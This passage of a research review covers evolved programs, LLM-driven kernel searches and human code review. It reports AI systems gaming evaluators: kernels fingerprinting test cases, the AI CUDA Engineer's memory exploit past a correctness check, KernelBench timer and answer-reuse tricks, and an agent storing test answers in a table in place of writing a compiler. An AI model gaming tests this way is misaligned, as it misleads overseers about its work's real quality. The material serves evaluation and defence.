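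The population's average error improved, but the best programs got worse, and an engineer would use the best one. With the coarser settings, the best simplified programs barely improved during the search. In one run on data about wet concrete, the 2.5% setting gave the same tree as exact simplification, while the other three reduced it to a single node, which is easy to understand but of little use. Part of the problem is that the setting is relative to the other differences in the tree, so it doesn't limit how far the program's final output can move.

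*Rethinking LLM-Driven Heuristic Design* (2026) describes a system in which a language model simplifies an evolved heuristic by merging duplicated branches and removing dead or redundant logic. The system accepts the rewrite if the average quality of the final solutions and the average efficiency with which the heuristic reaches them both stay within a small margin over a batch of problems. A language model can reorganise a program thoroughly, which random deletion can't do. But an average can stay the same when one problem in ten gets nine points worse and the other nine each get one point better. Spector and Helmuth's simplifier would reject such a change, because it compares every test separately.

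### Thompson's evolved circuit

An evolved circuit from the 1990s shows how hard it can be to tell which parts have no effect. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit evolved on an FPGA, a chip whose cells and connections an engineer can set by writing to its memory. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high output for one and a steady low output for the other. It could use 100 cells and had no clock, the regular signal that keeps the parts of an ordinary digital circuit in step. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task impossible.

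The search tested every candidate on the real chip with five half-second bursts of each tone. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit's output appeared perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson first simplified the circuit on paper by removing every wire and cell that was not on a path to the output, which left about half the cells. He then had a program pick cells at random, fix each one at a constant value, and keep the change if the circuit performed as well as before. Spector and Helmuth later used a very similar method for software. Thompson's final circuit needed only 32 working cells.

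The path tracing had ruled out some cells because no path led from them to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. Fixing one of them made it work much worse, although the output of that cell's function was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. The diagram showed the wires accurately, but it would not have shown either effect.

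Fixing certain cells in one corner at constant values did so little damage that the automatic scoring missed it, so the program accepted each change. By the time it had fixed all of them, the circuit was noticeably worse, and Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to decide which cells to keep. Any approximate simplifier that judges deletions one at a time can let small losses add up in the same way.

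The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it evolved. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range the chip had been exposed to during the search, centred on about 31 °C, but at 23.5 °C and 43 °C its output was no longer steady for one of the tones. Its score fell by about 7% when it was moved to another part of the same chip. Engineers later simulated the reduced circuit in software and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version worked.

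Newer chips differ from one another too. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four FPGAs of one model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6%, so a circuit that relies on exact timing could still fail on another chip of the same model.

Ordinary digital circuits are much less exposed to such effects, because each cell has time to settle before the next clock tick. This also protects the outputs of software that runs on them, but not its speed. Removing an unused instruction from a GPU kernel can change where the rest of the code sits in memory and make it run faster or slower, so an engineer who simplifies a kernel should time it again.

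Deleting an instruction that never runs can change a program's output. Helmuth and colleagues found that some Push programs count the instructions still waiting to run and use that number as a constant, so removing one of those instructions changes the constant. Two of their five simplifiers could therefore replace an instruction with a placeholder that does nothing when run but is still included in the count.

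### What happens during searches with language models

Pelleriti and colleagues provide the most detailed record of evolutionary coding agents. They collected 121 runs of four systems on six mathematical tasks in Python and ten C++ problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. Five language models wrote the changes, and each run lasted 100 rounds. The collection contains 10,672 different programs, along with their parents, scores and the prompts that produced them.

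Programs in these searches show little of the runaway growth seen in genetic programming. On the mathematical tasks, the median program grew by a third, while the number of numerical constants grew by 70%.

Pelleriti and colleagues found that the searches often restored lines they had deleted earlier. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added to a program had already been deleted from one of its ancestors, and this share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, the search replaced the line "cooling_rate = 0.99992" with "cooling_rate = 0.99988", restored the old line four rounds later, deleted it again four rounds after that, and restored it again after another five.

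The paper describes the 30% as exact repeats, but according to its appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. The share of exact repeats may therefore be well below 30%. Either way, a reviewer shouldn't assume that a line matters just because it is in the final program, since the search may have stopped while it was alternating between two versions.

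Few of the changes in a run led to the winning program. In the median run, the winner descends from the starting program in six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. A reviewer with the search log could read each change along that line of descent, which is far less work than reading the hundred or so programs in a run.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether a search would find the same program twice. They took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and, for each, gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the median replay reached 0.76 of the original score with a different program. This figure cannot establish their conclusion that the gain in score is broadly reproducible, because it compares whole scores rather than gains. If a parent scored 80 and its child 100, a replay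 that returned the parent would count as 0.80. In one of their examples, the replays scored 0.96 by going back to the parent.

The replays suggest that many other programs could have done a similar job to the winning one. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports a similar result from two simple methods. One generates many independent programs with a language model and keeps the best, and the other generates more with some of the working programs in the prompt. Both were competitive with much more elaborate searches. A team that can't understand its winning program might therefore do better to generate several alternatives and choose a readable one that scores well than to prune the one it has.

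To find out how much of the improvement came from constants, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model choose up to eight constants in each. A standard tuning method, which uses earlier results to decide which values to try next, then made 24 attempts to improve the constants while the rest of the code stayed the same. Tuning raised the scores of 22 programs. The researchers compared the tuned scores of 15 programs with the best scores from the full runs, and 13 matched or beat them. On one geometry task, the search reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

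The comparison suggests that the later rounds of evolutionary runs often achieve little more than tuning could, though the sample of fifteen programs is small and covers only mathematical tasks. To learn why a program works, a reader can start with an earlier version and treat many of the constants as values that happened to score well.

Values that raise the score on one set of tests can lower it on another. On the contest problems, the search received scores only from public tests, and the researchers later ran 30 of the results on the private tests that AtCoder uses for judging. Nine had improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, losing between 1 and 1,995 rating points. About as many improved on both, and the rest didn't change on the private tests. On one problem, the systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved on the public tests, but on the private tests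 OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

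## Experiments on behaviour the tests did not cover

A program can pass every test in a search and still misbehave in use. Pelleriti and colleagues' contest programs, for example, sometimes improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones. Hidden behaviour is anything, intended or not, that a program does in use and that neither the evaluator nor the reviewers saw.

Some hidden behaviour comes from paths that no test ran, like the branch of the squaring program that returns 0 for every number from 4 upwards. Some comes from programs that exploit the evaluator to get a high score without doing the work, for instance by making the clock stop early. People can also plant hidden behaviour, and testing gives little protection against someone who knows what the tests contain.

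More varied tests can reveal a fault on an untested path, but they may not help when a program exploits the evaluator. A program that stops the timer early will look fast on any input, so engineers have to repair the evaluator.

### Kernel searches with held-out settings

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran searches for GPU kernels and then tested each winning kernel on a setting that the search had never used. The tasks came from two suites, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography, and the kernels ran on an Apple M1 Pro chip. The language models Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote the kernels, and no prompt asked them to game the tests.

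In each round of a search, the model received the task description, the best kernel so far and detailed results from the last attempt, and wrote a new version. The evaluator ran the new kernel on a few test settings, typically three problem sizes, and gave it a score of zero if any answer was wrong. Otherwise, the score was the geometric mean of the kernel's speeds, each as a fraction of the hardware's maximum. The new kernel replaced the previous best only if it scored higher.

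After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final kernel on the held-out setting, such as a new problem size, a different prime number in the arithmetic, or less evenly spread data. Kernels receive such parameters when they run, and the task descriptions required the kernels to work for any values.

Sixty-five searches finished, and 53 of them produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the test settings. In 16 of these 53 (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting. Ten of the 16 kernels ran slower there than the starting kernel, two gave wrong answers, and four ran at about the same speed.

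### Four kinds of failure

Gallego attributes nine of the 16 losses to fingerprinting, in which code behaves differently when the input looks like one of the evaluator's test cases. In these nine kernels, the code for other inputs is correct, but the search did nothing to make it fast.

The clearest case is a kernel for sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs that multiplies *d* tables of numbers together. In every test setting, *d* was 2. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch for *d* = 2 that needs only three multiplications per pair of entries, and described it as "the benchmark case". Every other value of *d* goes to a general branch. The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the test settings, but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out setting, where *d* was 3.

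Engineers also routinely write special code for common cases. If 90% of an operator's computing time had been going to *d* = 2 and the rest to settings like the held-out one, this kernel would still finish the whole job about 4.5 times as fast. But the operator can't tell from the score that a slower branch exists, so someone has to find it and work out how often real inputs will reach it.

A reader could find this kernel's branch by searching the code for "d == 2". Another kernel that Gallego counts as fingerprinting has no such branch. It multiplies 128-bit numbers using arithmetic without carries. Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared subroutine to use a table of 16 values, which made the kernel 2.10 times as fast. The held-out setting used 256-bit numbers, for which the compiler puts 15 copies of the subroutine into each thread instead of three. The tables no longer fitted in the chip's fastest storage,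 and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the original speed.

The output was still correct, and Opus never mentioned the 256-bit mode in ten rounds of written reasoning. A reviewer would have seen a sensible optimisation. Gemini's kernel for the same task, which needs less of the fast storage, ran 3.44 times as fast as the original on the test settings and 4.13 times as fast on the held-out setting.

In two of the 16 losses, the untested code was wrong rather than slow. For a table-lookup calculation, Gemini wrote separate code for two prime numbers, but the tests used only one of them. The code for the other prime contained a constant that was off by 5 in about 9 billion. Gemini's kernel ran 36.5 times as fast on the test settings but gave wrong answers on the held-out setting. GPT-5.5 wrote code for the same prime with the right constant, and its kernel was correct and 27.2 times as fast on the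 held-out setting. A reviewer reading the two kernels would have to recompute the constant to tell which was correct.

Four more kernels passed the held-out test only because the task description revealed the held-out setting, which three of the twelve cryptography descriptions did by mistake. One description listed both values of the modulus, the number the calculation divides by to take remainders. The tests used 3329, and Gallego had held out 8380417. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate branch for each value, and the kernel ran 4.08 times as fast as the original on the held-out value. Gallego counts these four kernels among the successful transfers, although they provide little evidence about values that the descriptions didn't list.

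Three of the losses came from a method that suited the general pattern of the test data. One task sorts points into buckets and adds up the contents of each. Gemini's kernel relied on the points being spread evenly, as they were in the tests, where it ran 6.87 times as fast. In the held-out data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, and the kernel ran only 1.02 times as fast. The code contains no check for particular settings, so searching it for suspicious conditions wouldn't have revealed the problem.

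The remaining two losses were harmless. Both kernels were real improvements, but the starting kernel was already running close to the hardware's limits on the held-out setting. Excluding these two and adding the four kernels that had help from the task description brings the count to 18 of 53, or 34%.

The boundaries between the kinds are somewhat unclear. A language model graded the kernels, and Gallego checked the grades. A second model, which did not see the first one's grades, agreed with it on 15 of 21 kernels. The two agreed on 18 of 21 about whether the failure was harmless.

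Gallego ran most of the searches only once, but repeated three of the Opus searches. The new sumcheck kernel again ran slower than the original on the held-out setting, at 0.89 times its speed, but this time it had no branch for *d* = 2. Opus had sped up the arithmetic for the tested prime number and left the arithmetic for the other prime unchanged. The repeated search for a carry-less multiplication kernel found nothing faster than the original, so the fall to 0.34 occurred in only one run, which is too little to estimate how often such failures happen.

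### Hiding the held-out setting, and the wins that transferred

Gallego tested whether the disclosures had caused the extra branches by running the three affected tasks again with all three models, once with the original description and once with the held-out setting removed from it. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winning kernels had a branch written for the held-out setting. All four branches disappeared when the description no longer mentioned it. GPT-5.5 wrote a new branch for one held-out value, a digest width of 32 bytes, but this is a standard size that a model can get from public documents. The model also optimised the other widths, and the kernel transferred well.

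Seven of nine kernels passed with the disclosure and eight of nine without it, so removing it had no clear effect on how many passed. Gallego draws attention to GPT-5.5's kernel for the task with two moduli, which fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 without the disclosure. But the other two models both failed this task with the disclosure and passed without it. With one run per condition, these differences could easily be chance. The disappearance of the branches is much better evidence, because it happened in every case where a model had relied on the description.

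In the main experiment, 37 of the 53 wins (70%) transferred, or 33 (62%) not counting the four that had help. Some of these kernels are good models for engineers. One, written by Opus, sums points on an elliptic curve and reads every property of the curve from its inputs. It ran 2.70 times as fast on the test curve and 2.71 times as fast on a different one.

A win counts as transferred if the kernel is correct and at least 5% faster than the original on the held-out setting, even if most of the gain is lost. Opus's kernel for the table-lookup task fell from 44 times the original speed to 4.8 times on the held-out setting. That is still a clear improvement, but a team that had planned its capacity around the 44-fold speedup would have too few machines.

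### How much a search can inflate a score

Gallego also derives a limit on how far selection can push a measured score above the true one. Suppose the evaluator has N test inputs, drawn at random from the inputs that occur in use, and scores can vary over a range B. During the search, the evaluator returns k bits of feedback in total. If it reports only "better" or "worse" after each round, each report is one bit.

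With k bits, there are at most about 2^k different histories of feedback, so the search can arrive at only about that many different programs. For any one program, chosen before anyone draws the tests, a large gap between the measured and true scores is very unlikely, and it becomes exponentially less likely as N grows. Adding up these small probabilities over all the programs the search could have reached gives the limit. With probability at least 1 − β, the measured score exceeds the true score by no more than an amount of order

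B × √((k + ln(1/β)) / N)

If B = 1 and β = 0.05, ln(1/β) is about 3. Ignoring constants, the limit with 10 bits of feedback and 10,000 tests is √(13 / 10,000), or about 0.04. A program that scored 0.80 would then have a true score of at least 0.76, with 95% confidence. With 100 bits and 100 tests, the limit is √(103 / 100), slightly more than the entire range of scores, so a program's test score gives no guarantee about its true score.

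The exact formula replaces k with (k + 1) × ln 2 and N with 2N. It gives 0.02 for the first example and 0.60 for the second. A limit of 0.60 is technically a guarantee, but a program that scored 0.80 might have a true score of only 0.20.

Gallego's own searches were far outside the conditions in which the limit is useful. With three test settings and one bit of feedback per round for ten rounds, the limit would be 1.33 times the range. But the evaluator returned detailed speeds, about 1,920 bits over ten rounds. With that much feedback, Gallego would have needed about 67,000 test settings to bring the limit down to 0.1, compared with about 530 for one-bit answers.

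This is a worst case, and the real inflation may be much smaller. The limit also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real inputs. If they all come from one quiet week, the limit doesn't cover busy weeks.

Gallego proves that inflation about this large is possible if programs can recognise their inputs. Suppose that real inputs come in twelve equally common kinds and the evaluator has 48 tests. By chance, some kinds will be more common in the tests than others. A search can put the kinds into six pairs and, for each pair, try a program that does well on one kind and badly on the other. Comparing its score with a neutral program's shows which kind is more common in the tests. After six comparisons, the search can build a program that favours the more common kind in every pair. On real inputs, this program is no better than the neutral one, but in Gallego's simulation it scored about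 14 points out of 100 higher on the tests.

### Gallego's six design rules

Gallego draws six rules from the experiments for anyone who uses a held-out test to judge the result of a search:

1. Check that the task description doesn't reveal the held-out setting. At least one model wrote a branch for it in each of the three tasks where the description did.
2. Don't hold out a value from a short public list, because a model can cover the whole list. Unusual problem sizes are better. Two of the tests caught fingerprinting only because Gallego had chosen sizes of 192 and 1,536, while the models had written special code for powers of two.
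3. Don't rely on instructions. The sumcheck description prohibited building the value of *d* into the code as a constant. Opus's kernel obeyed, since it reads *d* from its input and then branches on it.
4. Search the code for conditions that test a setting, but don't expect this to find everything. It would have missed both the carry-less multiplication kernel and the wrong constant.
5. Measure speed on the held-out setting as well as correctness. Eight of the nine fingerprinting kernels gave correct answers there while running slower than the original.
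6. Report the cause of each failure as well as the overall rate, because a single percentage mixes harmless cases with serious ones.

The rule about instructions has the weakest support. The prompts prohibited one way of writing the code, but not giving the test settings special treatment. Gallego did not compare searches with and without a prohibition on such treatment. A direct instruction might reduce fingerprinting, but a team would still need the held-out test to check whether it did.

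A proof supports the advice on choosing values. If the held-out size could be any of 100,000 about equally likely values, a program that lists a few dozen of them gains almost nothing. Choosing values this way doesn't protect against code that responds to a whole range of sizes, or against a method like the bucket kernel's, which lists no values.

### The AI CUDA Engineer and KernelBench

The best-known exploit of an evaluator in a kernel search became public in February 2025. On 20 February, Sakana AI released a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's GPUs. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system had matched or beaten the standard PyTorch code on 186 of the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of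 50 times or more for a few operations. They also released more than 17,000 kernels, which they described as verified.

Outside programmers soon tried the kernels and could not reproduce some of the results. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted one user's finding that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana had publicly acknowledged the exploit by 24 February. The correction took only a few days because Sakana had published the code. A company that kept its kernels private would have had to find the fault itself.

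Later that year, much the same team published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) first ran their improved search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13x. The average fell to 1.49x when they excluded the flawed tasks.

In both of the flawed results described in detail, the fault lay in the task. One kernel multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix 51 times as fast as the reference code, but only because the reference code did a full matrix multiplication when it could have multiplied each row by one number. The other was 123 times as fast on a long calculation that ended by applying softmax to a list with a single entry. Softmax scales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, so the answer for a single entry is always 1, and the kernel used 1 and skipped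 the earlier steps. Both shortcuts are valid for the task as written, but an operator who read the speedups as a measure of the search's ability would have been badly misled.

The stricter benchmark runs kernels with several sets of starting values and input settings, and times them in more than one way. The best speedups on its tasks were about 2.5x. Some kernels for simple operations still lost speed on input shapes that the search hadn't used, while the kernel for a more complex block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

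KernelBench's maintainers made repairs of their own. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists four common exploits:

- The program contains no new kernel and calls an existing library instead.
- The program contains a new kernel but never runs it.
- The kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads the right answer from memory where the reference program left it.
- The kernel does its work where the timer isn't measuring, so it appears to take almost no time.

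In production, a program that calls a library may work well, though it isn't the discovery it appears to be, but a kernel that depends on answers left over from the reference program will fail as soon as it runs without that program.

The maintainers changed many tasks to run for 1 to 15 milliseconds, long enough to time properly, and added more varied random inputs. They also recommend comparing each result with the physical limit of the chip. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second in the usual 16-bit format. A kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds must be skipping work or evading the timer. This check is easy to run and doesn't require understanding the kernel, but it misses false speedups that stay within the limit. The maintainers report that new exploits still appear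 after each repair, and they advise inspecting any program with a high score.

### Numerical tolerance

An incorrect kernel can also pass a properly run test if the test allows too much error. Computers round results, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order may give slightly different answers. Evaluators therefore accept small differences. KernelBench's usual rule for 16-bit numbers allows an error of 0.01 plus 1% of the kernel's output. If the right answer is 0.005, a kernel that returns 0 will pass.

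Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, put 1,160 published kernels that had passed such tests into 13 working AI models. They replaced one operation at a time and compared the model's final answers before and after. At least one answer changed in 55% of the 2,739 comparisons. Usually only a few answers changed, and in 95% of the comparisons the model's accuracy moved by no more than half a percentage point.

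In 11 comparisons, though, accuracy fell by more than 50 points. In the worst case, the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B, a small language model, fell from 67.0% to 5.5% on a four-option general knowledge test, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Three replacements for this model's last layer passed the same kernel test, but on the knowledge test one left accuracy unchanged while the other two each lowered it by 59.5 points.

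A stricter tolerance would probably help, but Wang and colleagues found no simple relation between the size of an error and its effect. When they added errors of the same size to two different operations in one model, 73.6% of the answers changed in one case and none in the other. Engineers should therefore test a discovered kernel in the complete model before using it. This takes longer than testing the kernel alone, but it would have revealed all 11 large losses.

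### Cache policies, compilers and longer searches

Cache policies lose less performance than kernels. A cache policy determines which data a processor discards when its fast memory is full. In *MOSAIC*, Mhapsekar, Contreras and colleagues (2026) compared ten search methods on a processor simulator. They used seven programs for the search, then ran each method's best policy on three others. On those three, the processor completed 1.0% to 2.4% fewer instructions per cycle with nine of the methods, and 0.31% fewer with the researchers' own method, MOSAIC.

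These losses matter because the differences between methods are also small. On the programs used in the search, the best method was only about 4% ahead of the worst, and it lost 1.6% on the held-out programs and fell behind MOSAIC. Mhapsekar and colleagues adapted the competing methods themselves, so the ranking may favour their own, but the general loss on held-out programs is consistent with the other experiments.

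The choice of measure also affected the results. When the researchers rewarded policies for the share of requests the cache could answer, some policies raised that share but slowed the processor. They protected data that was easy to keep and made the processor wait longer for data it urgently needed.

The largest gaps between visible and hidden test results come from bigger programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks with reference solutions over 25,000 lines.

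In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its new program looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

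Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. Adding tests of combined features helped in some cases, reducing the gap for a database from 35 points to 9, but it widened the gap for the C compiler by 25 points. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that, in clear cases, a language model asked to judge the code detected exploits better than held-out tests did.

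Longer searches can make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that the share of runs that improved the visible score without improving results on hidden tasks rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100. We would expect this rise from Gallego's formula, since every step returns more feedback. But in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote their own tools, and later versions exploited kernel tests less often than earlier ones. The researchers selected these agents on other tasks and could not identify which rewrites reduced the exploitation.

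### An audit of evolved patches

None of this depends on language models. GenProg, a system from the late 2000s, used genetic programming to repair faulty software. It changed a program at random until the program passed its tests, including one that had exposed the fault. Its developers later reported repairs for 55 of 105 faults in widely used programs.

In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues audited the patches from GenProg and two related systems. They found that some of the test scripts checked only that the program had ended without reporting an error, not that its output was correct. With proper checks, GenProg produced patches that passed the tests for 18 of the faults, but it correctly repaired only two. Most patches in the audit only deleted a feature, and some created security holes.

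Qi and colleagues then built a system that could only delete code. It produced at least as many correct patches as each of the other three. Deletion often removes the symptom that a test checks for, and if no test covers the lost feature, losing it does not lower the score. Such deletions had mostly helped Helmuth and colleagues' evolved programs, but GenProg started with human-written software.

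### From benchmark rates to production rates

The rates in these experiments range from 30% in Gallego's searches to 74% for kernels in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, partly because the researchers count different things. Gallego counts only kernels that clearly improved on the tests, and checks whether any of the gain survives on one new setting. The resulting rate depends on the gain required, the length of the search and how unusual the new setting is. There were also only 53 such kernels, so the uncertainty from chance alone spans roughly 20% to 44%.

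An operator needs to know how often programs in production will cause trouble. That depends on how many winning programs have a hidden fault, how many of those get past review and trials, and how many then receive an input that triggers the fault. Benchmark studies estimate only the first. If 30% of winners have a fault, reviewers catch half of them, and one in ten of the rest receives a triggering input, then 1.5% of winners will cause trouble. If reviewers catch none and every faulty program receives such an input, the figure is 30%.

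The benchmark figures could overstate the failure rate for a company that can test every setting it uses, but understate it for a scheduler that runs for years while the workload changes. Even a rare input will probably turn up in that time. Measuring the rate directly would require operators' records of how many discovered programs they released, how long each ran, and which failed on inputs the tests had not covered.

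## Experiments with people reading and reviewing code

The number of hidden faults that reach production depends partly on how many reviewers catch, which researchers have studied in controlled experiments. Most of these experiments used human-written code with planted faults or, more recently, code that a language model wrote on request. Few used code that a search had selected.

### Reading evolved patches

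The closest experiment used patches from GenProg, the genetic-programming system for repairing faulty software. *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (Fry, Landau and Weimer, 2012) compared the original code with human patches and evolved ones for 32 faults in large C programs. Each participant read 23 extracts of 50 lines and answered a question about each, such as what value a variable has on a certain line. They were not allowed to run the code. The researchers analysed the answers of 102 people, after excluding participants who scored far below the average student.

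Some of the evolved patches came with comments from a documentation program, which described each change in the code's behaviour in the form "when calling A, if X, do Y instead of Z".

Participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the kinds of patch, but their speed did. Compared with the original code, they took 20.9% longer to reach a correct answer on human patches that had stayed in use, and 10.6% less time on evolved patches with generated comments. Fry and colleagues describe this gap in percentage points as a saving of about 30%. As a share of the time spent on the human patches, the saving is closer to 26%, and it was only just statistically significant.

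The human patches had only their programmers' own notes, so the generated comments might have helped just as much there. Without comments, the evolved patches did slightly worse than the human ones.

A reader can also understand exactly what an incorrect patch does. One fault concerned how the programming language PHP compares two strings, but GenProg's patch changed a different function, which strips unwanted characters such as spaces from the ends of a string. In the code as printed, the new version always removes exactly one character from the end, so it would turn "abc" into "ab". The patch passed more than 8,000 tests, and Fry and colleagues treat it as equivalent to the human repair. With the generated comment, participants answered questions about the patch 6% more accurately than questions about the original code. The patch came from the same collection of repairs in which Qi and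 colleagues later found few correct ones.

### Trust in evolved patches

Programmers seem to trust evolved patches less than human ones. Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, had 51 programmers rate repairs either by GenProg or by an experienced programmer called Bill. The programmers were willing to use 76% of Bill's repairs and 41% of GenProg's, although all the repairs passed their tests. Comments in the file headers made no difference.

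The two groups saw different code as well as different names, so either could explain the result. The programmers made 81 negative remarks about the clarity of GenProg's repairs and 53 about Bill's, which suggests that the code mattered. In an earlier experiment by Tyler Ryan and colleagues, which Alarcon and colleagues summarise, GenProg made every repair, but some participants believed a person had written them. Their trust in the supposed person fell after they read the repairs, while trust in GenProg stayed the same. People may have expected a human to write more natural code.

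Dongsun Kim and colleagues built a repair system that imitates common patterns in human fixes. In their study of 89 students and 164 developers, participants found its patches more acceptable than GenProg's. AlphaEvolve uses language models, which also imitate human code, so reviewers may accept its programs more readily than GenProg's patches, whether or not the programs are correct.

### Changing only the stated author

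Researchers can separate the effect of the author label from that of the code by showing different people the same code labelled with different authors. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) did this in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, where students reviewed 60 small code changes while lying in a brain scanner. The students accepted 78.0% of the changes labelled as a machine's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 84.4% of those labelled as a woman's. The researchers report a bias against machines, but the difference between the machine and man labels is less than two percentage points and could easily be chance. The students also had only 25 seconds to read each change.

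Labelling code as written by a person or a machine may affect where reviewers look. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) used an eye tracker to record the gaze of ten students as they reviewed six patches. The label had no significant effect on how many patches they accepted or how long they took. But they looked more at the code when they thought a person had written it, and more at the tests when they thought a machine had. The result is tentative because the sample was so small. If engineers do the same with machine-discovered code, they will focus on the tests, which the search has already optimised the code to pass.

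Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they read human-written Python, some of it falsely labelled as generated by a language model. The participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex pieces, but their eye movements showed no closer inspection. The researchers had planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't measure whether anyone found them, so the extra time may not have improved the reviews.

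*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. A note with each piece gave the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it was attributed to a senior engineer.

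Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study by Gai and colleagues, in which reviewers at a Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The lower ratings came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, whereas 98% of the Microsoft engineers used it to write code. However, some of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the AI note. The note also described a human author who had used a tool, so the Microsoft result may not apply to a program that no person wrote.

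Some people do prefer code that they are told a human wrote. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, recruited 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four security faults. Language models had written all the patches, but after each choice the researchers said that one of the two was written by a human and let participants choose again. Most ignored the information, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few said that its origin was the reason.

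These experiments measure whether people accept code. Acceptance is a useful measure only if people accept good code more often than bad. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), there is limited evidence on how reviewers' approval differs between human- and AI-written changes.

### Finding planted faults

Security vulnerabilities are hard to find in review because vulnerable code often works normally until someone attacks it. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. The developers worked alone on one unfamiliar application, so a team that knew its own code might do better.

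In 2021, Larissa Braz and colleagues tested whether people notice when a program accepts input without checking it properly. Their online experiment had 146 participants, most of them software developers. Participants reviewed a code change, then reviewed it again after the researchers warned them about the vulnerability. The warning helped, but many participants still missed the problem unless the code suggested a well-known kind of attack. Some of the improvement may have come from reviewing the code a second time.

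A second experiment, in 2022, compared separate groups of reviewers. Those asked to concentrate on security were much more likely to find a vulnerability, but adding a security checklist did not significantly improve the result further. This suggests that reviewers of machine-discovered code should at least know that a search can produce code that treats test cases specially. Even then, they may miss faults unlike any they have seen before, as Braz and colleagues' participants did.

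People are also poor at rejecting false statements about code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements of what should be true at some point in a program, such as "the total is never negative". They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgments of both kinds.

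Suppose that 90 out of 100 assertions are correct. At these rates, programmers would approve about 67 of the correct ones and 5 of the 10 incorrect ones. An approved assertion would have a 93% chance of being correct, compared with 90% before anyone checked. The programmers would also have rejected about 23 correct assertions.

### Understanding code that a model wrote

Programmers come to understand code as they write it, and may understand it less well when a model writes it for them. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the difference with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone and another with a language model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each method the participant had written and five in a ready-made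 version of the third, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participant to find them by reading the code.

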